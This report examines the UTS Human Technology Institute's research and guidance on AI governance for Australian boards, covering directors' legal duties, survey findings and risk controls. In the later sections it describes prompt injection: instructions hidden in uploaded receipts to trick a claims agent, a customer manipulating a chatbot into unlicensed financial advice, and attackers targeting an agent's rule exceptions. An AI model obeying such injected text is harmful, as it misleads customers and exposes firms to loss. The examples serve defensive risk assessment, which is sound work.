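# The UTS Human Technology Institute's research on AI corporate governance in Australia

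## What is the Human Technology Institute's program, and why is it aimed at company directors?

The Human Technology Institute (HTI) is a research and policy institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). Its lawyers, policy specialists and data scientists advise governments, companies and charities on new technology. Much of their work concerns AI governance, meaning the roles, rules, processes and checks by which an organisation decides on, controls and answers for its use of AI. HTI's August 2025 progress report, *Awareness to Action*, lists three professors as the institute's leaders. Edward Santow was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner before he came to UTS. Nicholas Davis, a former commercial lawyer, headed the World Economic Forum's Society and Innovation work in Geneva from 2015 to 2019. Sally Cripps is a statistician.

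HTI's AI Corporate Governance Program began in September 2022, about two months before the release of ChatGPT. Its first three phases, which HTI calls scoping, building and advocacy, ran until November 2024. In that time, staff surveyed and interviewed directors and executives, published *The State of AI Governance in Australia* (2023), and wrote a set of guides with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), a membership body. A fourth phase, from 2025 to 2027, focuses on financial services and not-for-profits.

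The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropy, funds the Human Technology Institute's (HTI's) *AI Corporate Governance Program* and renewed its support for the current phase. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the software company Atlassian and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG joined as advisory partners, though the Program's current web page lists only the first two. All three have a commercial interest in the subject, since Atlassian sells software with AI in it and the other two sell advice to companies that adopt AI. Gilbert + Tobin also supplied the legal research behind the summary of directors' duties in HTI's *Corporate Governance Snapshot*. HTI's authors took sole responsibility for the content of the 2023 report, and readers can check the legal argument against statutes and judgments.

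HTI aims its program at directors mainly because it holds that they already have a personal legal duty to oversee their companies' AI, so a board that waits for an AI statute before acting has misunderstood its obligations. The program also targets directors because boards approve large investments and set the limits on risk, and because the AICD gave HTI direct access to its 52,000 members, who downloaded the 2024 guides more than 8,000 times in the first week.

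### The laws that already apply

Australia has no general AI statute, and in December 2025 the federal government confirmed that it would not introduce one. When the Program started, many corporate leaders (HTI's term for directors and senior executives together) took the lack of AI-specific law to mean a regulatory "wild west". HTI calls this a dangerous assumption. Its answer is that technology-neutral law, which applies whatever tool a company uses, already covers most of what AI systems do. AICD and Human Technology Institute's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) sets out the main examples:

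- The Privacy Act 1988 covers personal information that a company uses to train, test or run an AI system. From 10 December 2026 companies must also disclose in their privacy policies that they use personal information in certain automated decisions.
- The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct, which includes inflated claims about what an AI product can do.
- Commonwealth and state anti-discrimination laws prohibit direct and indirect discrimination by sex, race, age, disability and other attributes. A model that has learned from biased records can breach them.
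- Under the law of negligence, a company must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to the people its AI affects.
- Work health and safety laws require employers to protect workers so far as is reasonably practicable, and New South Wales has added a specific duty about work that digital systems allocate.
- The Cyber Security Act 2024 and the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 impose security and reporting duties that AI systems may trigger.

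Copyright law and the Fair Work Act, under which employers must often consult staff before a major workplace change, complete the guide's list.

Courts apply old, general duties to new technical failures. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*, decided in February 2026, Justice Derrington (2026) dealt with a financial firm that suffered a cyber attack after neglecting its defences. The regulator relied on the firm's general duties as a licence holder, including the duty to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". The case is decent support for HTI, but FIIG admitted the breaches and agreed to the penalty, so nobody contested the reading of the law at trial. The defendant was also the company rather than its directors.

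Existing law can apply to AI without being sufficient. At an HTI symposium in January 2024, Joseph Longo, then chair of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and markets, rejected the idea that AI is an unregulated "wild west". He titled his speech "We're Not There Yet: Current Regulation Around AI May Not Be Sufficient". HTI agrees with both points, so it tells boards that the law already binds them and also asks government for more law.

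### From the company's breach to the director's

Most of these laws bind the company, but directors also have personal duties under the Corporations Act 2001, chiefly the duty of care and diligence in section 180(1). A director must act with the care that a reasonable person would show in the same office, with the same responsibilities, in a company in the same circumstances. The standard is objective, so a director is not excused for meaning well or for not understanding the technology. It does vary with the role, so the chair of a bank's risk committee must do more to meet it than an ordinary member of a small charity's board.

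In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, New South Wales Chief Justice Andrew Bell (2026) gave the usual reading of *ASIC v Healey*, a 2011 case about directors who approved faulty accounts. On that reading, directors need not have unlimited knowledge, but each must take "a diligent and intelligent interest in the information available".

Section 181 adds a duty of loyalty, which requires directors to act in good faith in the company's best interests and for a proper purpose. A director who steered an AI contract to a friend's struggling start-up would probably breach it. Approving a bad system through inattention probably would not be a breach, so disputes about the oversight of AI should mostly concern section 180.

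Directors also have a defence in the business judgment rule, section 180(2). A director satisfies the duty of care if they made the judgment in good faith for a proper purpose, had no material personal interest in it, informed themselves to the extent they reasonably believed appropriate, and rationally believed that it served the company. The belief needs arguable reasoning behind it, but the reasoning does not have to convince a court. On current authority the director has to prove all this, although some judges have suggested that the rule works as a presumption in the director's favour. The rule does not protect a director who never made a decision. In *ASIC v Rich* (2009) Justice Austin held that someone who "simply neglected to deal with proper safeguards" had made no business judgment about them.

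When a company's breach of the law leads to a breach by its director, lawyers call it "stepping-stone" liability. The company breaks the law, or runs a foreseeable risk of breaking it, which exposes it to penalties and lost reputation. A director who failed to take reasonable steps against that risk has breached section 180. The leading authority is *Cassimatis v ASIC* (2020), an appeal by the two directors of the collapsed advice firm Storm Financial. In a passage that Bell quotes, Justice Thawley said that a company's circumstances under section 180 include "any breach or potential breach of law by the corporation". Courts still seem to favour this approach. Mallesons' *Oversight Annual digest of cases against directors commenced or concluded in 2025* (2026) describes courts as ready to hold directors personally accountable when their conduct exposes the company to regulatory breach.

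However, the company's breach does not prove that a director breached their duties. Justice Michael Lee restated the test for directors in March 2026 in *ASIC v Bekier*, a case about the directors and executives of a casino company. Where a director approved a course of action or failed to prevent it, the court weighs its potential benefits to the company against the reasonably foreseeable risks. Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196* (2026) reproduces the court's summary of this test.

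### A lender's scoring tool

Suppose a consumer lender buys a tool to score loan applications. The vendor trained it on past lending decisions, and it marks people down for gaps in employment. Women take more career breaks, so the tool rejects them more often than men with equally good repayment records. If the lender cannot show that penalising these gaps is reasonable, it has discriminated unlawfully, even if no one on its board knew.

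Ms Rao is a non-executive director of this lender, so she sits on the board but does not manage the business. Before the vote, she asked how the tool performed for women and for men. The risk team gave her test results, and she questioned the gap they showed. She voted for the tool after the team adjusted it and agreed to retest it every six months. The minutes record all of this. A vendor update then brought the bias back between two tests.

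Her position looks strong. Section 189 of the Act presumes that a director's reliance on information was reasonable if it came from an employee she reasonably believed to be competent and she relied on it in good faith after making her own independent assessment. Her questions are evidence of that assessment. She can also invoke the business judgment rule, since she made a judgment and informed herself first.

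Mr Lang sits on the board of a rival lender that bought the same tool. He watched the vendor's presentation, voted to buy the tool and never asked about bias, then or later. Section 189 does not protect him, because he had no information about bias to rely on. His defence under the business judgment rule is doubtful. He decided to buy the tool, but he considered no safeguards, and he would have to persuade a court that he reasonably thought a sales presentation was enough.

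Even if a director has no defence, ASIC would still need to prove that a reasonable non-executive director of that lender would have asked. This becomes easier to prove the more central automated scoring is to the business. Foreseeability should not be hard to show either, because the Human Technology Institute gives gender-biased credit scores as a standard example of AI failure. Each publication that does so makes it a little harder for the next director to call the risk unforeseeable, so HTI's guidance may end up raising the standard it describes.

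If Ms Rao had received the bad results and voted yes without doing anything about them, she would be worse off than Mr Lang, because directors who learn of a problem have a duty to inquire into it. The women whom the lenders refused gain nothing from section 180 in either case. Directors owe that duty to the company, so the women's remedy is against the lender under discrimination law. The duty protects outsiders only to the extent that harm to them also hurts the company, through penalties, lawsuits or lost trust. Some of the harms HTI lists, such as carbon emissions from excessive AI use, may never affect the company in these ways.

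### *ASIC v Bekier*

ASIC sued eleven directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment Group, mainly over two matters. One was Star's dealings with Suncity, a "junket" business that brought high-spending gamblers to the casino and had reported criminal links. The other was misleading statements to Star's bank that hid the use of China UnionPay cards for gambling. Customers obtained more than A$900 million with those cards between 2013 and 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026).

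Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. On 5 March 2026 Justice Lee found that Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, and Paula Martin, the former chief legal and risk officer, had breached section 180. He dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC has said it will not appeal the dismissal. He found four of the seven alleged breaches proven against Mr Bekier and all three against Ms Martin (Hanrahan 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). In June he imposed a A$700,000 penalty and a six-year disqualification on Mr Bekier, and a A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year disqualification on Ms Martin (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*).

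The two executives' failings included not reporting serious problems to the board. Justice Lee held that non-executive directors may rely on management without checking unless they know, or with ordinary care should have known, of facts that make this reliance unsafe. They need not involve themselves in operations, but they must take reasonable steps to put themselves in a position to guide and monitor management. They must also give their own attention to important matters that belong specifically to the board, rather than delegate this to others. They cannot use the length of the board papers as an excuse for not reading them.

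Justice Lee held that if an officer never had certain information, it is irrelevant that a reasonable officer with that information would have taken steps the actual officer did not. On that reasoning, ASIC could not simply argue that Mr Lang would have stopped the tool had he seen test results. It would have to show that, given what he knew at the time, he was careless not to ask. Not having asked therefore gives him some protection, though less than ignorance of a hidden problem would.

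A&O Shearman's *ASIC v Bekier* notes that the thin written record helped Star's non-executive directors, because ASIC could not establish what they had known or discussed beyond it. The law firm calls this a precarious foundation for a defence and advises directors to engage with material risks and make sure the minutes show it. That advice seems right, particularly for a risk as widely known as bias in credit scoring. But the case does not clearly show that directors who fail to ask questions will face consequences.

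*Bekier* also raises a question about HTI's choice of audience. The people the court punished were executives, and section 180 binds them as officers just as it binds directors. If AI goes badly wrong at an Australian company, a chief risk officer who failed to pass on a bad test result seems more exposed to liability than a board member who never saw it. HTI had already concluded in 2025, for practical reasons, that its guidance should extend beyond the board to key managers, and *Bekier* adds a legal reason.

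### What the courts have said about AI

*Bekier* became known among lawyers partly for Justice Lee's remarks on AI, which were separate from the case's result. He was discussing board papers, which he thought had grown from a modest bundle into "an electronic publishing project", in a passage quoted in AICD's *AI and board reporting*. He accepted that many directors were probably using AI informally to prepare for meetings and saw nothing inherently wrong with such help, but he objected to private, unregulated reliance on machine summaries. He thought that boards should adopt formal policies on using AI and that the technology could not replace a director's own judgment.

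Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of AI in corporate governance* that no earlier Australian judgment had considered how boards use AI. But none of the breaches ASIC alleged depended on AI, so Justice Lee's remarks about it were not needed to decide the case and do not bind later courts. The remarks also concern how directors read their board papers. HTI's argument is about how companies use AI on customers, staff and the public, which Justice Lee did not rule on.

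Bell has come closest to connecting the two. In his May 2026 lecture, he suggested that a company's use of AI might now be one of the important matters that the board itself must handle, so that the minimum care every director owes includes knowing about it in detail. If a court adopted that view, HTI's position would more or less have judicial authority, and Mr Lang could no longer say that he had left the scoring tool to management. But Bell said only that this "might be argued", in a lecture where he said he would mostly raise questions without answering them.

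No Australian court appears to have held a director liable over a company's use of AI. Bell expected such litigation "down the track", and ASIC named the poor use of AI among its enforcement concerns for 2025–26. The American cases he describes relied on different legal grounds. In *Fortis Advisors v Krafton*, a Delaware court found a breach of contract after a chief executive followed ChatGPT's advice on escaping a US$250 million payment. Investors in the United States also reportedly filed 51 AI-related class actions between 2020 and 2025, many of them about exaggerated claims for the technology. If Australia follows that pattern, the first case against a director may well concern what the company said about its AI, and a case about a biased model like the lender's could come later.

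## What do its surveys show about how Australian companies govern AI?

HTI surveyed corporate leaders in 2022–23 and again in late 2025. In the first survey, most companies were using AI or planning to, but very few governed it systematically. In the second, nearly all were using it or planning to. The results HTI has quoted from the second survey do not show whether governance has caught up with use. Most of the evidence on that comes from other organisations, which also report a gap between the two but measure it differently.

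### The 2022–23 study

Lauren Solomon and Nicholas Davis surveyed 268 directors and senior executives for the Human Technology Institute's *The State of AI Governance in Australia* (2023). They also interviewed 30 leaders and, with KPMG's Board Leadership Centre, held workshops with 50 directors. The research took place between December 2022 and April 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release.

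In the survey, 64% of respondents said their organisation was using AI or planning to: 37% reported limited use, 8% reported use across functions, and 19% reported only plans. The five most common areas were customer service, marketing and sales, clerical work, human resources, and product development. HTI notes that three of the five directly affect consumers, employees or job applicants.

The Human Technology Institute also reports that most of the 268 leaders did not know where and how their organisations used AI. Such leaders could easily say their organisation uses no AI when it does, so the 64% figure may well be an underestimate.

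The governance figures were much lower. Only 10% of organisations had an AI strategy, and 13–14% had ethics principles for AI or data. Among those already using AI, 46% said they carried out risk assessments. But in the workshops and interviews, where Solomon and Davis could ask follow-up questions, only 4 of the 80 participants described a structured system for governing AI. HTI therefore called its survey figures optimistic.

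Four in 80 is 5%. Even if the 80 had been a random sample of Australian leaders, the true share could have been anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Directors who attend a workshop on AI are also presumably more interested in the subject than most, so the share across all companies may have been lower.

However, a company can put AI through its ordinary IT approvals and risk committees without having what a researcher would recognise as an AI governance system. The AICD and Human Technology Institute accept in their 2026 guide that not every organisation needs a dedicated structure. Most of the 80 leaders were directors, who may not know everything that management does. The 5% is therefore best read as the share of leaders who could describe such a system when asked. Some of their companies were probably doing more than they knew, but this is still a bad result for boards that are supposed to oversee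 AI.

Directors and executives also disagreed about whether AI was on their company's risk register, the list of dangers the company tracks. Of the directors, 35% said it was, compared with only 12% of executives. Executives work with the register more closely, so many directors may have assumed a control that did not exist. The gap could also partly reflect differences between companies, because HTI surveyed individuals, and the directors and executives may not have come from the same firms. If the directors sat on the boards of larger firms, for example, they may have been right about their own registers.

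Leaders with more experience of using AI tended to rate its risk as either very high or very low. Experience may have taught some of them how AI fails and made others complacent. Both groups may also have been right, since a company that uses AI to sort invoices faces less risk than one that uses it to screen job applicants. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is correct, or whether the leaders who gave low ratings need a warning. That would require details of what each company used AI for and what had gone wrong.

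### From 64% to 90%

For its 2025 survey, HTI questioned 419 directors, senior executives and other decision-makers, and 90% said their organisation was using AI or planning to. In the guide, AICD and HTI describe this as a sharp increase from 64%.

Chance alone does not explain the rise from 64% to 90%. Under simple random sampling, the 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* among *n* respondents is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 6 points either way for the 64% and 3 points for the 90%. The margin for the 26-point difference is a little over 6 points, so the true rise would be between about 20 and 32 points.

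This calculation assumes that HTI drew both groups at random from the same population. The samples differ in at least one way, because the second included "decision-makers" as well as directors and senior executives. People closer to daily operations may know about AI tools that directors don't. Differences in recruitment could also matter, especially if one of the invitations appealed more to people already interested in AI.

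The mix of company sizes could also have changed. The guide quotes figures from the government's National AI Centre that put AI adoption in 2025 at 82% among organisations with 200 to 500 employees and 33% among micro-businesses. If both of HTI's samples had contained only these two kinds of company, and adoption within each kind had stayed the same, the larger companies' share of the sample would have had to grow by 53 points, say from 30% to 83%, to raise the total by 26 points. A shift that large seems unlikely, so company size probably explains at most part of the rise.

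Some of the rise between early 2023 and late 2025 probably also comes from leaders noticing AI their organisations already had. Most respondents in 2022–23 did not know where their organisations used AI, and vendors have since built generative AI into ordinary office software and advertised it heavily.

The 90% figure does not represent Australian business in general. Most Australian businesses are small, and the guide cites 2026 research by National Australia Bank that puts AI use among small and medium-sized enterprises at 42%. HTI's figure also includes companies that only plan to use AI, and it treats a company with one chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

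The 2025 survey also covered agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out steps towards a goal with some independence. Nearly a third of organisations (32.5%) reported at least one use, and another 12.9% planned one. The leading areas were IT and security, marketing and sales, and back-office work. The 32.5% includes organisations with only one use, but even a single agent may need controls that a drafting assistant does not, because it can act before anyone checks its output. Cyber security was the AI risk that most concerned respondents for board oversight.

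In June 2026 AICD and HTI described the full results as forthcoming. In November 2026 HTI's web page for the survey report still listed only the 2023 edition and its summary. The guide quotes results on adoption, agents, risks and responsibility, but these do not update the 10% of organisations with an AI strategy or the 13–14% with ethics principles. If HTI asked those questions again in the same words, the answers would be the best available test of whether governance has improved.

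### Who is responsible

HTI asked the 2025 respondents which role or roles were primarily responsible for making sure that AI systems operate safely, lawfully and responsibly. They could give several answers:

| Role | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Chief executive or managing director | 52.9% |
| Chief technology, information or data officer | 46.1% |
| Legal or compliance executive | 31.8% |
| Risk executive | 23.4% |
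| Board | 21.8% |

The shares add up to 176%, so the average respondent named nearly two roles as "primarily" responsible. Sharing the work can be sensible, since a lawyer and an engineer will notice different problems, but it becomes dangerous when each assumes the other has checked. The survey question doesn't distinguish between these situations.

Small and medium-sized organisations more often named the chief executive, while those with more than 200 staff most often named a technology executive. A technology chief knows the systems well but is often also responsible for getting them running, so it is more important that someone else can object.

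The question was about who makes sure that systems operate properly, which is mostly a job for management. A respondent could leave out the board and still know that directors must oversee the managers who do it, so the 21.8% for boards doesn't prove that most leaders misunderstand directors' duties.

### What workers told HTI

Directors and executives cannot reliably report some of what happens in their companies, including shadow AI, the tools that staff use without approval. *Invisible Bystanders*, which HTI published in May 2024, studied how Australian workers experience AI and automation. HTI carried out the research with the firm Essential Media, and describes workers as bystanders while their employers developed and introduced AI. In the 2026 guide, AICD and HTI cite the study's finding that employers' engagement with workers is often limited.

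The program report describes the study as qualitative, although the Human Technology Institute's *Australian consumers and workers have clear expectations around AI use* (2025) calls the worker research "quantitative", apparently by mistake. A qualitative study can show how people come to feel excluded and what they would have said if asked, but not what share of Australian employers exclude them. It also suggests a weakness in the leaders' surveys. If managers rarely ask the people who use a system how it performs, they may report that it works well because they have not heard otherwise.

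### How other evidence compares

ASIC's Report 798, *Beware the gap* (October 2024), covered a narrower group of 23 licensed financial firms, which had 624 uses of AI in operation or development. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and more lacked one on telling consumers about AI. This supports HTI's findings, particularly because biased credit decisions are a familiar danger. However, more than half of the firms did have a fairness policy, far above the 13–14% with ethics principles in HTI's first survey. Financial firms would be expected to do better because they are heavily regulated and ASIC's review came later.

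The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024*, by the research firm Fifth Quadrant, provides another check. The firm surveyed 413 people in charge of AI strategy through an online business panel in March and April 2024. All worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that had deployed AI or were doing so. According to HTI's summary, 78% said their use of AI was in line with responsible practice, but only 29% had implemented such practices.

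The same respondents supplied both figures, so sampling cannot explain that gap. Many of them seem to have counted good intentions as good practice. HTI found something similar in 2022–23, when 46% of AI users said they did risk assessments but hardly anyone in the workshops and interviews could describe a system. In both cases the figure fell sharply once the researchers asked for specifics, which is a reason to distrust any survey that only asks companies whether they use AI responsibly.

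On adoption, the Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* is closest to HTI's 2025 survey. Its 344 respondents held a range of roles in organisations of different sizes. Nearly nine in ten reported AI use, but 64% said their organisation had yet to offer any AI training. The Governance Institute also reports, in *Call for business to bridge the growing AI divide*, that 46% of respondents had no AI training themselves and only 10% had advanced or formal qualifications. This lack of training makes HTI's advice harder to follow, because the advice relies on staff and boards that understand the technology.

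The same survey gave some reason for calm in 2025. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisation used AI in only one isolated function, and 65% of those using AI used it to create content. A small firm that only drafts marketing copy with AI probably needs a short policy and someone to check the copy, so treating its lack of an AI strategy as a governance failure would exaggerate the problem.

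Two surveys from 2026 suggest that formal governance is still uncommon, though both were commissioned by companies that sell business technology. *Australian firms adopt AI faster than governance rules* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on research by Konica Minolta and the analyst firm Omdia. *Australia lags on AI governance as adoption races ahead* (Tarre, 2026) covers a 13-country survey by Oxford Economics for the software company SAP, which found that Australia was below the global average for readiness.

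| Source | Respondents | AI use | Governance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Technology Institute, 2022–23 | 268 directors and senior executives | 64%, including plans | 10% had an AI strategy |
| Fifth Quadrant, 2024 | 413 AI strategy decision-makers | All, by design | 29% had implemented responsible practices |
| Governance Institute of Australia, 2025 | 344 people in various roles | Nearly 90% | 64% had offered no AI training |
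| AICD and Human Technology Institute, late 2025 | 419 leaders and decision-makers | 90%, including plans | Not comparable |
| Mitchell, 2026 | 305 IT and business decision-makers | 83% | 21% had a formal governance or policy framework |
| Tarre, 2026 | Australian part of a survey of over 2,600 leaders | Not comparable | 22% felt mostly or fully ready |

The figures in the last column, from 10% in 2022–23 to a little over 20% in 2026, can't be read as a trend because the questions are too different. A company can have a policy without a strategy, and feeling ready is different from having either. The 21% reporting a formal framework is also much higher than HTI's 4 in 80, but it is easier to say that a framework exists than to explain to an interviewer how it works. Governance has probably improved since early 2023, given how little there was then, but it is unclear by how much. On the 2026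 figures, most Australian organisations using AI still lack a formal framework for it.

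## What does the institute tell boards to do?

HTI tells boards to decide what they want AI for and how much risk they will accept, to make a named executive accountable for AI, and to check that the controls work. Much of this is ordinary corporate governance. The more specific advice covers AI agents, outside vendors and, since September 2026, how to estimate the financial cost of an AI failure.

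### Where harm comes from

In its 2025 progress report, the Human Technology Institute sorts the harms of AI by source:

- An AI system fails to perform as intended, for example by giving poor investment advice.
- Someone uses AI maliciously or misleadingly, for example to write personalised phishing emails.
- An organisation overuses AI or uses it recklessly, for example by running so much facial recognition that it erodes people's privacy.

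These call for different responses. Testing can catch bad investment advice before customers receive it, and good security blocks many phishing emails. Neither would stop the facial recognition, which may work as its designers intended. Someone has to decide whether the company should use it at all, and for a large deployment the board should decide. The first *Director's Guide*, in 2024, put malicious and reckless use in a single category. Separating them seems an improvement, because a company can stop its own reckless use but can only defend itself against criminals.

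Harm to other people can create commercial, reputational or regulatory risk for the organisation. A firm that gives bad investment advice could face all three if it pays compensation, loses clients and is fined.

### From eight elements to an operating model

HTI's 2023 report urged companies to invest in four broad areas. By 2024 the advice had grown into eight elements, which AICD and Human Technology Institute set out mainly for directors of Australia's 300 largest listed companies:

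1. Roles and responsibilities
2. Governance structures
3. People, skills and culture
4. Principles, policies and strategy
5. Practices, processes and controls
6. Supporting infrastructure
7. Stakeholder engagement and impact assessment
8. Monitoring, reporting and evaluation

Each element came with actions for the board. Under supporting infrastructure, for example, directors should confirm that they broadly know where the organisation uses AI, and management can show them this in an inventory. Under stakeholder engagement, they should consider whether people can appeal against an AI-produced result.

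In January 2024 HTI discussed the elements with 90 leaders from business, government and civil society. Many organisations had adopted principles, policies and governance structures, but fewer had backed them with clear controls or ongoing checks. Organisations seem to have started with the parts a committee can complete by writing a document. HTI reports that the group named stakeholder engagement, people and culture, and monitoring as the hardest elements.

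In the June 2026 guide, AICD and Human Technology Institute replaced the eight elements with the AI Governance Operating Model, which HTI developed while advising organisations. It has four parts and twelve components:

| Part | Components |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Strategic direction; AI risk appetite and values; prioritisation and resourcing |
| Structure | Accountabilities, roles and responsibilities; decision-making and escalation; oversight and reporting |
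| Practices | Compliance; risk management; AI policies and procedures |
| Enablers | AI technology and infrastructure; AI literacy and responsible AI culture; stakeholder engagement |

Most of this regroups the eight elements. Risk appetite, the kind and amount of risk an organisation will accept, used to be listed among the controls and is now one of the first things a board decides. Monitoring and evaluation no longer has its own heading and falls mainly under oversight and reporting. Removing the heading may be a mistake, given how hard the leaders in 2024 found monitoring and evaluation.

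The advice on using existing risk frameworks has also softened. In 2024 AICD and HTI warned that IT risk frameworks were "largely unsuited for AI governance". They now expect many organisations to manage AI within their existing risk frameworks and add controls where needed. The two positions are compatible because a company-wide risk framework covers more than IT, but the newer advice is much easier for a small organisation to follow.

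The 2026 version covers AI agents in far more detail. The AICD and the Human Technology Institute advise organisations to document which tasks an agent may perform, limit what it can read, change or do, and log its actions. An agent may work around the clock across several systems, so its errors can compound before anyone notices. The guide also expands the advice on vendors, whose models often run on another company's cloud. It advises boards to find out which other companies a supplier relies on, what happens if the system goes down, and whether the contract gives the organisation a right to test the system and be told about incidents. The main additions on cyber security are advice to fix software flaws quickly and to test AI systems by attacking them.

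A new final part covers return on investment. The authors recommend measuring it for one use at a time and counting the costs of training staff, checking quality and buying tokens (the units of text AI suppliers charge for). They describe the evidence on returns as mixed. One study they cite found that 80% of organisations had seen no tangible effect on profit from generative AI, while 64% of respondents in a KPMG survey reported real business value. Both could be true, because a manager can value time savings that don't increase profit. KPMG sells advice on AI, so its figure deserves some caution.

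### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose a home insurer wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions and settle contents claims of up to A$1,000. Management expects the agent to pay about 40,000 claims a year.

The board starts with strategy and asks what the agent is for. Management replies that customers wait nine days for small payouts and that assessors have too little time for large claims. The board approves the project and sets its risk appetite. The agent may pay a claim but never refuse one, and management must suspend it if more than 3% of the settlements that staff check are wrong. The board also delays the launch by three months and pays to clean up the policy documents, because an agent that draws on outdated wording will misstate what customers are covered for.

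The chief claims officer is accountable for the agent's results, and the chief risk officer, who has no stake in the launch, can stop it. Both must tell the board immediately about any serious incident and otherwise report every quarter.

Management handles most of the work on practices. The legal team checks the privacy, consumer and insurance rules. Engineers give the agent access only to the claim it is handling, so it cannot change a customer's bank details, and the payment system rejects any payment over A$1,000, even if the agent requests it. Every action goes into a log. Before launch, staff test the agent on old claims whose correct outcome they know and try to trick it with instructions hidden in uploaded receipts. After launch, human assessors handle every claim the agent does not pay and review a random 5% of the claims it does pay.

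That sample comes to 2,000 claims a year. If 2% of settlements are wrong, reviewers should find about 40 errors and can estimate the error rate to within roughly 0.6 percentage points. This is precise enough for the agent as a whole but not for small groups of customers. If 3% of claimants have limited English, only 60 of them will be in the sample. Reviewers would expect about one error among them at the normal rate, and two or three if the agent failed these customers twice as often. That difference is too small to detect reliably, so the insurer should check a much larger share of these customers' claims.

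For the enablers, the insurer trains its assessors to question the agent's decisions and keeps enough assessors to take over if the agent fails. It should also consult them early. HTI's June 2025 guide, *From Invisible to Involved*, sets out how to engage workers at every stage of an AI project, and follows its earlier research on workers as "invisible bystanders". Assessors probably know which claims look simple but aren't. They will also want to know what the company plans to do with the time it saves.

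The first quarterly report covers the number of claims paid, the error rate, complaints, incidents and the full cost per claim. Reviewers found 17 errors in 500 claims, or 3.4%, so management has suspended the agent. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be 2%, and the suspension may prove unnecessary. But it does little harm, because assessors can take over. Because of the board's rule, nobody had to argue about whether 3.4% was tolerable, and the executives who had backed the agent might well have said it was.

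The insurer could not blame the AI agent for its mistakes. The AICD and the Human Technology Institute describe agents as IT systems, not employees or contractors. They cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's attempt to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot's misleading statements. Australian courts have not yet ruled on the question.

### Putting a price on AI failures

The insurer's board chose its 3% limit by judgement. *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), HTI's latest guide, written with the Actuaries Institute, offers a more formal way to compare risks. It is for risk managers and executives, and draws partly on the 27 financial services respondents in HTI's 2025 survey. Of these, 20 called their management of AI risk effective, but only 12 said their organisation carried out risk assessments on its own use of AI. The guide presents these results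 as indicative only, because the sample is too small to be evidence about the whole sector.

The guide covers four questions, the first being who is accountable for AI risks. It recommends that whoever deploys a system not be the only judge of its risk. The business should run the system, a separate risk team should challenge it, and auditors should check that the arrangement works.

The institute advises boards to leave each AI risk with the specialists who already handle that kind of problem. The security team would handle an attack on a chatbot, for example, and the compliance team would handle unfair pricing. Both teams would tag these risks as AI-related so that the board can see the total. This seems better than a separate AI risk department, which would know less about both security and pricing.

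To quantify a risk, the authors adapt a method from cyber security called Factor Analysis of Information Risk. It has five stages, which they illustrate with a customer chatbot:

1. **Threat.** A customer uses prompt injection, text crafted to make a model ignore its instructions, to get financial guidance the chatbot should not give. The estimate is two to five attempts a month.
2. **Vulnerability.** The chatbot's filters are weak, so the authors rate this as high.
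3. **Loss event.** The chatbot gives personal financial advice that the company's licence does not cover, and the customer acts on it and loses out. The estimated chance is 10–25% per quarter.
4. **Loss distribution.** Enforcement action, compensation, legal costs and lost reputation come to between A$500,000 and A$5 million per incident, with most incidents near the bottom of the range.
5. **Controls.** Better filters, human review of flagged conversations and regular attack testing cut the chance to 1–3% per quarter and the cost to between A$100,000 and A$1 million.

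Multiplying the quarterly chance by four and then by the cost gives a rough expected loss per year. Before controls, it is between A$200,000 (0.10 × 4 × A$500,000) and A$5 million (0.25 × 4 × A$5 million). After controls, it is between A$4,000 and A$120,000. If the controls cost A$50,000 a year, the company should buy them on any of these figures. If they cost A$1 million, the decision depends on where the expected loss before controls falls within its 25-fold range.

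The example also has no figure for how often a customer acts on the chatbot's advice and is harmed by it. Two to five attempts a month is 6 to 15 a quarter, so a 10–25% chance of a loss in a quarter implies that each attempt has between about a 0.7% and a 5% chance of causing one. That can be consistent with the authors' statement that standard prompt injection often succeeds against unprotected chatbots, because many successful attempts may not harm a customer. The numbers are only illustrative, and a company with a new kind of system will have little data to replace them with. The method may be most useful for making a team write down its assumptions so that others can challenge them. Most financial firms use a chart of likelihood and impact instead, which doesn't show the assumptions behind a rating.

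A longer example is about a bank's agent that can open accounts and transfer money. The Actuaries Institute estimates the loss from a successful attack at between A$250,000 and more than A$10 million. The most important control is a fixed rule outside the AI model that blocks high-risk actions, like the insurer's A$1,000 payment limit. The paper warns about exceptions to such rules. If the bank lets its agent bypass the rule for hardship requests outside business hours, attackers can target that exception, and losses could rise back towards what they would be without controls.

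The last question is which controls suit which uses. The guide has menus of controls for internal productivity tools, customer chatbots, credit decisions and insurance claims. It also has a form that scores a system from 1 to 4 on six dimensions, including its autonomy and the sensitivity of its data. The highest score decides the treatment, however low the others are. The insurer's agent would score at least 3 because it directly affects customers' finances, so it would need an independent review and regular reports to the board or its risk committee. If the vendor refused audits and could change the model without notice, the agent would score 4 and the board would have to approve the launch.

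### How Telstra changed its AI council

These reviews take time, and a company can have too many of them. Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, previously sent high-impact uses of AI to a Risk Council for Data and AI. The AICD and the Human Technology Institute report concerns that the council overlapped with existing functions and could not keep up as AI use grew. Telstra redesigned it as the AI Risk Oversight Council, which considers only risks specific to AI and leaves privacy and cyber security to the teams that already check them. The company also rewrote its forms in plain English and put the approval process on one platform. Staff had to complete training before they could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which led to more than 18,000 completions.

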